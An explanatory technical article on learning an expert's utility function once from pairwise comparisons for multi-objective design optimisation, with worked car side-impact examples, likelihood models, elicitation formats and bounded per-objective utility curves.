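# Learning an Expert's Utility Function Once from Pairwise Comparisons for Multi-Objective Optimisation

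## The problem: many objectives, one expert, limited time

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for a design that does well on several measures at once, when improving one measure tends to worsen another. Engineers face this problem whenever they set a product's adjustable parameters. They can use mathematics to rule out any design that another beats outright, but an expert must choose among the remaining compromises. The expert can usually say which of two designs is better, but can rarely write down the rule behind that judgement. One remedy is to learn an approximation of the rule once, from the expert's comparisons of past designs, and then have a computer use it in place of the expert during the search.

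A much-used test case is the side impact of a car. The engineer chooses seven thicknesses, which *Bat Algorithm* (2012) lists: the inner panel and the reinforcement of the B-pillar (the post between the front and rear doors), the inner floor side, the cross members, the door beam, the reinforcement along the door's beltline, and the roof rail. One setting of all seven is a design, written x. Its outcome, y = f(x), is the list of measured results. In DESDEO's *Car side impact design problem*, a page from the documentation of an open-source optimisation library, the outcome has three parts, and lower is better for each: the weight of the car, the pubic force on a passenger, and the average velocity of the pillar that withstands the impact. The first two have short formulas:

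weight = 1.98 + 4.9x₁ + 6.67x₂ + 6.98x₃ + 4.01x₄ + 1.78x₅ + 0.00001x₆ + 2.73x₇

pubic force = 4.72 − 0.5x₄ − 0.19x₂x₃

Thickening the cross members (x₄) by one unit therefore reduces the force by 0.5 kilonewtons and adds 4.01 units of weight. The expert has to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because the formulas don't determine it. The true utility e(y) represents this judgement as a function that gives a higher number to an outcome the expert would rank higher. In *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*, Khan, Dietrich and Wirth (2022) pose the task as finding the design x that maximises e(f(x)) when e is unknown.

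The function f is unknown in a milder sense, because anyone can find its value for a given x by evaluating it. In the test case this takes almost no effort, because the formulas are approximations that researchers fitted to simulation data (Tanabe and Ishibuchi, 2020, *An Easy-to-use Real-world Multi-objective Optimization Problem Suite*). In practice, each evaluation may require a full crash simulation or a physical trial.

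### Dominance and the Pareto front

When lower values are better, a design x dominates another design x′ if it is no worse on any objective and strictly better on at least one, that is, if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x′) for every objective i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(x′) for at least one j. Consider three invented outcomes for the car, given as (weight, force, velocity): A = (25, 4.0, 12), B = (27, 4.0, 12.5) and C = (30, 3.6, 12). A dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since C is heavier but puts less force on the passenger. A design is Pareto-optimal if no feasible design dominates it, and the outcomes of all such designs form the Pareto front.

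If an expert always prefers the dominating outcome, their best attainable outcome lies on the Pareto front. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) assumes this of any typical user. The assumption needs care when outcomes are raw measurements. In the crash study in *Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation with preferences over objectives* (Abdolshah, Shilton and colleagues, 2019), for example, the front of a car should be neither too rigid nor too soft. If it is too rigid, the force of the impact injures the passenger, and if it is too soft, the frame intrudes into the cabin. If stiffness itself were recorded as an outcome, neither lower nor higher values would always be better.

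Showing the expert the whole front means computing a number of points that grows quickly with the number of objectives. With two objectives, the front is typically a curve that a few dozen points can describe. With m objectives, it is in general a surface of m − 1 dimensions. Taking ten steps in each direction gives 10 points for two objectives, 100 for three and 10,000 for five. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) defines a set of designs as covering the front within a tolerance if, for every Pareto-optimal design, the set contains a representative within a factor γ of it on each objective.

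The growth of the front is known exactly for one artificial benchmark, mOneMinMax, whose objectives count the zeros and ones in blocks of an n-bit string. With m objectives, its front has (2n/m + 1)^(m/2) points, a formula that *A First Running Time Analysis of the Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm 2* (2024) uses in its proofs. For n = 24, that is 25 points with two objectives, 169 with four and 2,401 with eight. Dominance also rules out fewer solutions as objectives are added, until the front hardly narrows the choice at all. In combinatorial problems that *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites, fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with twenty.

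Finding these points requires evaluating f, which can be slow. Tanabe and Ishibuchi cite a study of supersonic wings in which evaluating 4,480 designs took about 100 hours on a supercomputer, or roughly 80 seconds each. Their own evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of designs over many generations, were allowed 10,000 evaluations per run, while an earlier study used 550,000. At 80 seconds each, 10,000 evaluations would take nine days and 550,000 would take almost a year and a half. The supercomputer is old, but any simulation that takes about a minute would lead to similar run times. Even a finished front is hard to use when there are four or more objectives, because it is difficult to plot clearly.

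### Before, during or after the search

An expert can give a judgement after the search, during it or before it. Researchers speak of a posteriori, interactive and a priori methods.

Asking afterwards means computing the Pareto front first and then letting the expert pick from it. The expert can do other work while the computer runs, as *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure* (2008) points out, and does not have to describe any preferences in advance. However, this approach takes many evaluations, and much of that computation is wasted because the expert will reject many or most of the designs. Picking also takes time, and each new product variant requires a new front and another round of picking.

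Interactive elicitation saves evaluations by steering the search towards the part of the front that matters to the expert. It suits cases in which the expert does not fully know their preferences beforehand or learns about the feasible trade-offs along the way, two conditions that *ParetoChat* (2026) names. But the expert has to be available during the search. If each question concerns the results of a fresh experiment, the expert must also wait for the experiment to finish, which *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) calls disruptive and time-consuming. Its method reduces this disruption by letting the expert compare hypothetical outcomes, predicted by a statistical model, in short sessions between batches of experiments. The paper treats a single session, after which the expert is no longer involved, as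 a special case.

Asking for the expert's preferences before the search requires one session, and the search then has only one number to maximise. If the same judgement applies to the next product, the expert only has to check the result of the next search. The session can also be short. Khan and colleagues describe an automotive case with 15 parameters and 9 outputs, in which the experts supplied eight rules for ranking 30 past examples. Comparing every pair of examples would have required 435 judgements.

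The usual objection to this approach, stated in *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011), is that people find it hard to define preferences before they have seen any feasible solutions. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) cites work in which preferences fixed in advance led to faulty decisions. Having the expert compare past designs partly answers the objection, because the expert then judges outcomes that real designs produced. But past designs may lie well short of the front, in which case the expert has not seen the trade-offs there. Experiments are needed to measure how much this worsens the results in practice.

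### Searching with few evaluations, and two meanings of "offline"

Bayesian optimisation is a common search method when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. The program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the designs already evaluated. For any untried design, the model gives a predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, which is high where the predicted result is good or where it is uncertain enough that the actual result could be good. An optimiser finds the design with the highest score, the engineer evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the model for the next round. The number of evaluations is modest. Ip and colleagues allowed 100 evaluations on their synthetic problems, and Khan and colleagues ran 800 iterations.

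The surrogate utility g(y) is a learned approximation of the expert's true utility e(y). It is different from the statistical model of f, which papers in this field also call a "surrogate". Once g is learned, the search can maximise the single number g(f(x)) without exploring most of the Pareto front.

The word "offline" has two meanings in this literature. In offline elicitation, the expert answers every question before the search begins, and the search may still evaluate f as often as the budget allows. In offline optimisation, the search works from a fixed data set and cannot evaluate f again. Only the first meaning applies to learning a utility once. Yao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) study the second setting in *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data*. Annadani, Belakaria and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Guided Diffusion for Multi-Objective Offline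 Optimization*, motivate it with drug design, where chemists test candidate molecules in one large batch rather than one after another. The "preferences" in their paper are a model's learned predictions of which of two designs dominates the other, not an expert's judgements.

### Why comparing is easier than writing the formula

Suppose the expert for the car tried to write e(y) as a sum of weight, force and velocity, each multiplied by a coefficient. The ratio of two coefficients sets the rate at which the expert would trade one objective for another, such as how much extra weight to accept for a given reduction in force. The expert would have to name this rate for every pair of objectives, and each rate would have to hold across the whole range, for a light car as for a heavy one. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024), a survey of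 the two fields, treats specifying such rates as the central difficulty of asking for parameters directly. As a sign of this difficulty, it cites the twenty-four methods for estimating additive utilities that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had already listed by 1967.

Richer formulas have more coefficients to elicit. If the value of one objective depends on the levels of the others, the utility may need a multilinear form, with a scaling coefficient for every combination of objectives. For n objectives, there are 2ⁿ − 1 of these coefficients. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) calls this number "quite daunting". It is 7 for the car and 511 for a product with nine outputs.

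To make a comparison, the expert only has to say which of two outcomes is better, or that they are equal. Hüllermeier and Słowiński cite psychological work from the 1970s that found people are more confident making decisions than explaining them. Khan and colleagues likewise say that engineers' knowledge is largely implicit and does not translate into a precise and complete formula. But a comparison carries little information. It shows which outcome the expert prefers but not by how much, so a method that relies on comparisons needs either many of them or some other source of knowledge.

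### From multi-attribute utility theory to preference learning

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the older approach its standard form in 1976. Their multi-attribute utility theory breaks a judgement into one function per objective and combines the functions, most simply by adding them. An analyst obtains each function by questioning the decision-maker about that objective. In 1982 Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos reversed the procedure with a method called UTA. The decision-maker first compares familiar alternatives, and a linear program then looks for a sum of functions that best reproduces those comparisons.

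Machine learning researchers approached the same problem differently. In 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani showed how to fit a Gaussian process to pairwise comparisons, and by 2010 Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier had edited a book called "Preference Learning". In 2017, Javier González and colleagues combined preference learning with Bayesian optimisation, with the expert answering questions during the search. In 2022, Khan and colleagues did not consult the expert during the search, and added rough prior knowledge to compensate for having few comparisons. The best-known related method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on human judgements collected beforehand.

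According to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, preference learning assumes that a true preference exists and tries to recover it from data, whereas multiple criteria decision aiding, the tradition to which UTA belongs, holds that the decision-maker has no preferences beforehand and that the decision-aiding process helps to construct them.

### One utility for past and future designs

Learning a utility once requires a strong form of the first view, in which a single, stable e must apply both to the designs the expert compared and to the designs the search will propose. Khan and colleagues state this requirement explicitly. Their past examples may come from different product variants, each with some parameters already settled, but the same evaluation must apply to all of them and to the new target.

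A utility function learned once may not remain accurate. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, a study of vehicle design, observe that the preferences people express vary with context, contain random noise, and evolve as people come to understand the trade-offs. Noise is probably the least serious of these problems, since a probabilistic model can tolerate some contradictory answers. Context matters if the new product differs from the old ones in a way that changes what counts as good. Khan and colleagues concede that customers' expectations differ and that some variants are outliers, so they keep a human to check the final design. Evolving preferences are harder to deal with, because the search reveals new trade-offs only after the questioning is over.

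A change in preference moves the chosen design further in some problems than in others. Liu and colleagues give an example with one design variable and two objectives, both linear in that variable. The best design is always at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in the weights can move it to the other end. When they make the objectives curved, the best design moves gradually as the weights change.

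Some researchers would drop the assumption altogether. *Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization with Interactive Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) states that preferences generally don't exist at the start and form during the decision, and *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) replaces the single utility with a mixture of several. Interactive methods also assume that the expert can give stable answers, as *ParetoChat* notes, but the expert is present to correct an earlier answer. The assumption seems safest where the expert has judged the same kind of product for years by settled criteria, and weakest where the product is new to everyone.

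## Turning comparisons into a utility function

Learning the surrogate utility g requires a list of outcome pairs in which the expert has marked the better one, and a formula that scores how well a candidate g agrees with the list.

### From rankings and rules to pairs

If an expert sorts N past designs from best to worst, the program can derive a comparison for every pair, N(N − 1)/2 in total. Fifty designs give 1,225 comparisons, but the expert doesn't have to judge every pair. Each answer can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible, so sorting fifty designs takes at least 215 answers in the worst case, and a good sorting procedure needs only slightly more. The remaining comparisons follow by transitivity, since an expert who prefers C to A and A to B should also prefer C to B.

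A rule can also replace the sorting. Suppose the expert's rule is "rank by noise level first", and four past designs measured 61, 64, 64 and 70 decibels. The rule orders five of the six pairs without the expert seeing them, and the next criterion decides the tied pair. In the automotive case of Khan and colleagues, the eight rules produced eight different rankings of the 30 examples. Any two different rankings disagree about at least one pair, so if all eight go into the data, no single g can satisfy all of the comparisons they supply, which number up to 3,480.

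Rules can also produce comparisons that the expert would have answered the other way, because experts usually describe a simplified version of how they judge. An expert who says they rank by noise first may still prefer a slightly louder design that is much lighter, but the rule would rank the quieter design higher.

### Probit, logistic and hinge

Let d = g(y) − g(y′) be the gap in utility between an outcome y that the expert preferred and the outcome y′ that lost. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from an ideal expert, whose answer has probability 1 if d is at least zero and probability 0 otherwise. Under this formula, one slip by a real expert is enough to rule out the true utility. They therefore assume that the expert perceives each utility with a random error from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference between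 two such errors has standard deviation √2σ, which gives the probit formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ(d / (√2σ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The logistic formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Khan and colleagues use this logistic model. It follows from the same reasoning if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, instead of a Gaussian one. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, describe a version that multiplies d by a scale factor β. With β = 1.8, its curve almost coincides with the probit curve when the noise in the gap has standard deviation 1.

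Both formulas make the expert equally likely to choose either option when the gap is zero, and nearly certain to choose the better one when it is wide. Wang and colleagues find this more realistic than a fixed error rate, since people mostly err on close calls. But an expert can misread a chart however wide the gap is. At a gap of four noise units, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 32,000 under the probit formula and 1 in 1,300 under the matched logistic one, so a single mistake on such an easy pair distorts a probit fit more than a logistic one.

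Wang and colleagues themselves train their model with the hinge loss, which is a penalty rather than a probability:

loss = max(0, 1 − αd)

The program learns the positive number α along with g. The penalty is zero when the gap exceeds 1/α and grows linearly as the gap shrinks below that. It is simple to compute and tolerates some wrong answers, but it doesn't model how often the expert errs, so any estimate of uncertainty has to come from another method.

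### A likelihood worked out by hand

The likelihood of a candidate g is the probability of all the expert's answers under g. With the probit or logistic formula, the program computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers.

The three car outcomes from before, written as (weight, force, velocity), are A = (25, 4.0, 12), B = (27, 4.0, 12.5) and C = (30, 3.6, 12). In this example, the expert ranks them C, A, B. Each measurement is rescaled so that 1 is the best value in its range and 0 the worst, using ranges of 20 to 40 for weight, 3 to 5 for force and 10 to 14 for velocity. The rescaled outcomes are A = (0.75, 0.5, 0.5), B = (0.65, 0.5, 0.375) and C = (0.5, 0.7, 0.5).

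Let g be the weighted sum of these values with coefficients 2, 4 and 2. Then g(A) = 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5, and similarly g(B) = 4.05 and g(C) = 4.8. The gaps are 0.3 for C over A, 0.45 for A over B and 0.75 for C over B. The logistic formula converts these gaps to probabilities of 0.574, 0.611 and 0.679, and their product, 0.238, is the likelihood. The table shows the same calculation for other coefficients.

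| Coefficients (weight, force, velocity) | C over A | A over B | C over B | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 2 | 0.574 | 0.611 | 0.679 | 0.238 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.354 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.119 |
| 20, 40, 20 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.942 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.137 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.151 |
| 0, 80, 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Coefficients of 4, 2 and 2 give the car's weight the most importance, so they rank A above C, whereas the expert preferred C. Their likelihood is half that of 2, 4 and 2.

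Most of the information comes from comparing C with A. C scores higher exactly when the coefficient for force is more than 1.25 times the coefficient for weight. Comparing A with B adds almost no information, because A dominates B and any g that favours lower values ranks them as the expert did. For this reason, the program in Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, shows people only pairs in which each outcome is better on at least one measure. The pairs in a ranking of past designs are not selected this way, and many of the 1,225 may give no information about trade-offs.

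### Ties

The probit and logistic formulas have no term for "equal". Khan and colleagues list "equal" as a possible answer, but their likelihood covers only pairs with a winner. The software described in BoFire's tutorial *Preference Learning with the Pairwise GP* drops tied pairs and prints a warning. Dropping them loses information, since a tie shows that the gap in utility is small.

One remedy comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1956 that a person states a preference only if the gap in utility between two options exceeds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, use this idea to build a likelihood that allows for ties that are not transitive. For example, if three options have utilities of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and the threshold is 0.6, the expert cannot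 tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but prefers the third to the first.

Dewancker and colleagues use a gradual version, in which the probability of "equal" is 2Φ(−|d|/σ_E). This probability is 1 when the gap d is zero, 0.32 when the gap equals σ_E and 0.05 at twice that. For the hinge loss, Wang and colleagues suggest adding |d| as the penalty for a tied pair, so that any nonzero gap increases the loss.

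### What comparisons can and cannot identify

If the expert never errs, the answers determine only a ranking. For any increasing function h, the utilities g and h(g) put every pair in the same order, so they fit the answers equally well. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 for B, A and C fit as well as 1, 2 and 1,000. The choice between g and h(g) makes no difference when each design's outcome is known exactly, because the same design maximises both. It matters when the program averages utilities over uncertain outcomes or over several candidate functions, because an average depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

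Choosing a function family removes much of this freedom. If g has to be a weighted sum of fixed terms, h(g) usually isn't one, and only the overall scale stays open. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the true utility x₁ + 2x₂. From 20 error-free comparisons, they could recover the ratio of the two coefficients but not their overall scale, which doesn't affect the order of the outcomes.

An expert's errors also show how far apart the utilities are. Suppose an expert judged the same pairs many times, choosing C over A 73% of the time and A over B 73% of the time. The logistic formula gives a gap of 1 for each pair and predicts that the expert will choose C over B 88% of the time. This fixes the utilities up to a common shift, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no gap, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes. However, the gaps are measured relative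 to the size of the expert's errors, because doubling both g and σ in the probit formula leaves every probability the same. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) therefore treats σ as known, while Lin and colleagues estimate it from the data together with the other settings of their model.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which concerns the training of language models, argues that choice frequencies can badly misstate how much an improvement matters. An expert would almost always choose a car that is one kilogram lighter and otherwise identical, or one that halves the force on the passenger. The logistic formula therefore makes these two gaps in utility equally large. In the paper's experiments, gaps inferred from choice frequencies were poor predictors of the numerical ratings that people gave directly. The paper also points out that real data sets typically contain each pair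 only once, so there are no frequencies to learn from. The same is true of a single ranking of past designs. The scale of a utility function learned from such a ranking comes from the assumed formula and the program's built-in assumptions about g, so an engineer should not give that scale much weight.

The order is easier to recover. BoFire's example simulates 120 noisy comparisons among 40 designs with two adjustable parameters. Ranking 500 new designs by the learned utility gave a Kendall's tau of 0.894 against the true ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

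### Utilities between 0 and 1

Engineers often want a utility that runs from 0 to 1, so that they can read it as a score, but this range is too narrow for the logistic formula at unit scale. The largest possible gap, between a perfect outcome and a worthless one, is 1. At that gap, the expert's probability of picking the perfect outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, which implies that the expert would pick the worthless one 27% of the time. For a 99% chance of picking the perfect outcome, the gap would have to be about 4.6.

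This can change which g fits best. In the table, the coefficients 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 sum to 1 and rank all three cars correctly, but their likelihood is 0.137, barely above the 0.125 expected from three coin tosses. Putting all the weight on force gives a higher likelihood, 0.151, even though that function gives A and B the same value. This happens because the logistic curve is almost straight when all gaps are small, so the likelihood depends more on the sum of the gaps than on whether each has the right sign. If both functions are multiplied by 80, the likelihood is 0.942 for the correct ranking and 0.5 for the force-only function.

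Khan and colleagues avoid the problem by learning the coefficients without requiring them to sum to 1, then dividing them by their sum. They also do this because the constraint would make most combinations of coefficients invalid, and good ones would be hard to find. Dividing by a positive number preserves the ranking but changes the probabilities, so anyone who wants to predict the expert's answers from the rescaled utility must use the original sum as β.

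### Why the best fit overfits

Maximum likelihood, the obvious way to choose g, fails when no candidate has the highest likelihood. In the table, multiplying the coefficients 2, 4 and 2 by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the likelihood from 0.238 to 0.942. Larger factors bring it arbitrarily close to 1, so no set of coefficients is best. The same happens whenever some g in an unbounded family reproduces every answer with a clear winner.

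*ResponseRank* (2025) cites the condition for a best fit to exist when a model gives each design its own utility. The comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every design to every other. A consistent ranking never meets this condition, because nothing beats the top design. Maximum likelihood therefore has no finite solution when the expert makes no mistakes.

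The single best fit also doesn't show how much the answers leave undetermined. The three comparisons of cars allow any ratio of force to weight above 1.25, so the true ratio could be 1.3 or 13. A more flexible g leaves more undetermined, such as how steeply the utility rises between two examples.

Khan and colleagues measured the effect with simulated experts. They fitted g to the 45 comparisons among ten examples, using a family of functions that already included the expert's rough knowledge. On four test problems, the maximum-likelihood fit ranked 10,000 random outcomes with a Kendall's tau of 0.52, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.37. Averaging over many functions that were plausible given the same answers raised these values to 0.88, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.56. With fifty examples, the advantage of averaging shrank to 0.05 or less. For a plain weighted sum, which has only one coefficient per objective, the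 two approaches differed by at most 0.08 even with ten examples, and neither was always better. Each figure is an average of only five trials, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are consistent with overfitting by flexible functions.

An easier remedy is to penalise extreme functions. Chu and Ghahramani do this by assuming beforehand that g is smooth and moderate in size, which keeps the best fit finite.

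Multiplying the probabilities also creates false confidence, because it treats every comparison as independent evidence. A ranking of fifty designs gives 1,225 comparisons, and each design appears in 49 of them. If the expert misjudges one design, that can make many of those comparisons wrong together, so the ranking provides much less evidence than 1,225 separate judgements would. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person comparing room temperatures. They gave each of 16 temperatures one fixed error and fitted the models to 80 pairs. The model that assumed independent errors fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and understated its uncertainty. A model with one shared error per temperature did better.

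### Pairs, rankings or groups

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tested which kind of question works best. Their program learns a utility during the questioning and adds one new item per round. They compared four formats:

- **Pairwise:** the user compares the new item with the winner of the previous round.
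- **Ranking:** the user inserts the new item into a sorted list, and the program uses each pair of neighbours in the list.
- **Clustering:** the user picks the best item and divides the rest into groups. With four good items and five bad ones, this gives 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 comparisons.
- **Top-rank:** the user ranks the best few items and leaves the rest in one group.

In simulations with five objectives, the pairwise format did worst, especially when the simulated user made large errors. Ranking generally did best, though its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant at the higher error level. However, the formats were compared by number of rounds, and a ranking round takes more work. The simulated user judged every item afresh in each round, with new errors, so a ranking round with ten items contained ten judgements, compared with two in a pairwise round.

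The user study compared the formats by time instead. Fifty people recruited online chose between job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home, following a written description of what a fictional person wanted. In the one minute they had for each format, they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three formats led to jobs of similar utility, so ranking lost its per-question advantage when time was equal. Participants still named ranking as their favourite most often, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised the researchers.

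Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the pairwise and ranking formats to choose among 75 settings for traffic signals, judged on 11 objectives. They answered 22 and 20 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 ranking questions. Each spent longer on the format they used first, so the times are little help in comparing the formats. Both experts preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise questions.

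These experiments tested how quickly a program finds one good item when it can choose its queries. Offline elicitation starts from a fixed set of past designs and needs a g that is accurate for new designs. Ranking seems better suited to this because the pairwise format shows that a losing item is worse than the winner, but often not how the losers compare with each other. Zintgraf and colleagues show two examples in which ranking produced a visibly better approximation of the whole utility function. They also expect full rankings to become impractical when there are many items. An expert with fifty past designs could instead rank only the best few, or state rules and have the program sort the designs.

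## Narrowing the possible utility functions with rough expert knowledge

An expert usually knows things about their own judgement that a list of comparisons doesn't contain. For the car, they might say that a lower weight is better, that reducing the force below a certain level no longer matters, or that safety is more important than cost. These statements are too imprecise to serve as a formula, but each one rules out many candidate functions g before the expert compares any designs.

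### How a statement replaces comparisons

For a product with nine outputs, the expert can say in a minute whether lower or higher is better for each one. Learning this from pairwise comparisons would take at least nine perfectly chosen comparisons, because there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of directions. It would take many more if the comparisons were between past designs, because two designs usually differ in most of their outputs and the expert's answer doesn't show which difference decided it.

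Knowing each objective's direction also settles every pair in which one outcome dominates the other. If the objectives were unrelated, one outcome would dominate in half of all pairs when there are two objectives, in a quarter when there are three, and in only 1 in 256 when there are nine. With many objectives, knowing the directions therefore helps mainly by limiting how g can behave between and beyond the examples.

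If a measurement stops mattering beyond some value, g has to be flat in that measurement past that value. Comparisons are a poor way to discover this, because the program would need pairs that differ mainly in that measurement, with both values past the threshold. The expert would call such pairs equal, and the logistic likelihood has no term for that answer.

An expert's statement that safety counts more than cost becomes an inequality between two weights. If the program initially treats all objectives alike, this inequality removes half of the possible combinations of weights. A complete order of importance leaves 1 in 6 combinations for three objectives and 1 in 120 for five. Abdolshah and colleagues used an order of importance to steer a search directly, without learning a utility function.

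Such an inequality only has a clear meaning once each objective has a range, because a weight in a sum of scaled terms measures the value of moving an objective from the worst end of its range to the best. Suppose the force on the passenger ranges from 3 to 5 kilonewtons, the car's weight ranges from 20 to 40, and both have the same importance. Reducing the force by one kilonewton is then worth as much as reducing the car's weight by 10 units. If the engineer narrows the car's weight range to 20 to 30, the same reduction in force is worth only 5 units. An expert therefore needs to see the ranges before ordering the objectives.

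An expert can also look at one outcome and name the objective that most needs to improve, which Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) call an improvement request in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*. They take the answer to mean that, at that outcome, the utility rises faster in the named objective than in any other, with some allowance for error. With ten objectives, one answer gives nine inequalities between slopes. The researchers tested requests and comparisons separately and together on two benchmark problems, and on one of them the combination worked better than either alone. Their expert answered during the search, but the outcomes could equally come from past designs.

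### One bounded curve for each objective

Khan and colleagues turn directions and thresholds into settings of a formula. Each measurement y is first scaled and then converted to a utility between 0 and 1:

u_s = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

u = min(1, max(0, m · ((u_s − b)/d)^pw))

The surrogate utility is the weighted sum of these terms, one for each of the k objectives:

g(y) = w₁u₁(y₁) + … + w_k u_k(y_k), with every weight positive

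| Parameter | Effect | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| y_min, y_max | Ends of the range in which the measurement matters | The expert, or the lowest and highest observed values |
| m | Direction: 1 for rising, −1 for falling | The expert if the direction is known, otherwise learned |
| b | Point on the scaled range where the slope meets zero utility | Learned |
| d | Length of the sloping part | Learned |
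| pw | Curvature: 1 gives a straight slope | Learned within limits, or fixed |
| w | Weight of the objective in the sum | Learned |

For example, with m = 1, b = 0.2, d = 0.5 and pw = 1, the utility is zero up to u_s = 0.2, rises linearly to 1 at u_s = 0.7, and stays there. At u_s = 0.45, the middle of the slope, the utility is 0.5. With pw = 2 it would be 0.25, because the curve starts slowly and steepens. With a power below 1, the curve starts steeply and flattens, so the first improvements count most.

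A more common formula is u = min(1, max(0, a · u_s^pw + b)). It can produce the same straight slope with a = 2 and b = −0.4, but neither number shows where the slope starts or ends. The sign of a determines the slope's direction and its size determines the steepness, so an engineer who knows only the direction can't choose a value for a. Khan and colleagues add that plausible values of a and b are hard to specify in advance. With few comparisons, the initial assumptions about these values can strongly affect the result.

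They also object that the common formula may never reach a utility of 1, but their own formula has the same problem for some settings. For example, with m = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 1, the utility at y_max is only 0.5. A rising term reaches 1 by y_max only if b + d is at most 1, and a falling term reaches 1 by y_min only if d is at most b.

Restricting the weights to positive values excludes no rankings, because a negative weight on a rising term ranks outcomes the same way as a positive weight on the matching falling term. The sum can also include other kinds of terms. In the automotive case, a system that detects when something is pinched, Khan and colleagues added an F_β score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real events detected. The program learns β, which sets the relative importance of the two shares.

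### Why the program should not learn the bounds

In one of Khan and colleagues' artificial test problems, an objective ranges from 0 to 8 and higher is better, but the simulated expert's utility stops rising at 4. If the engineer knows this and enters bounds of 0 and 4, an outcome of y = 3 gives u_s = 3/4 = 0.75. With b = 0, d = 1 and pw = 1, the utility is also 0.75. If the engineer knows only the full range and enters 0 and 8, then u_s = 3/8 = 0.375. The program can still reach the same utility by learning d = 0.5, because 0.375/0.5 = 0.75.

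The two settings describe the same function for every y from 0 to 8. The expert's statement saves the program from finding d = 0.5 from the comparisons, but it doesn't add a new shape to the family. With only ten past examples, this kind of help improved the ranking on all four test problems.

The example also shows why the bounds should not be learned together with b and d. Many combinations would produce the same function, so the comparisons could never identify a single one. Khan and colleagues give two further reasons. First, the lower bound must be smaller than the upper one, so half of all combinations are invalid. Second, if both bounds are given the same starting distribution, they are more likely to lie close together. For two values drawn evenly from the same range, the average gap is a third of that range, and small gaps are the most likely. Without enough data to correct this,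 the utility would jump from 0 to 1 over a short interval. The engineer should therefore take the bounds from the expert or from the observed minimum and maximum.

### A flaw in the formula for curved terms

A lower car weight is better, so m = −1. With bounds of 20 and 40 and b = d = 1, a weight of 25 gives u_s = 0.25 and (u_s − b)/d = −0.75. When pw = 1, multiplying by m gives a utility of 0.75.

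Other powers cause trouble because the printed formula raises −0.75 to the power before multiplying by m. With pw = 0.5, this means taking the square root of a negative number, which has no real value. With pw = 2, the square is 0.5625, and multiplying by −1 makes it negative, so the formula replaces it with 0. Every car would then receive a utility of 0 for its weight.

The remedy is to apply the direction and the lower limit before the power:

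u = min(1, (max(0, m(u_s − b)/d))^pw)

This version gives 0.87 for pw = 0.5 and 0.56 for pw = 2, and matches the original formula when pw = 1. It also corrects rising terms, which have the same problem below b. For example, with b = 0.2, d = 0.5 and pw = 2, the original formula gives a utility of 0.16 at u_s = 0 instead of 0. Khan and colleagues set pw = 1 in their benchmark tests, so the flaw doesn't affect those results, but learning a term's curvature requires the corrected order.

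### Reading the learned function

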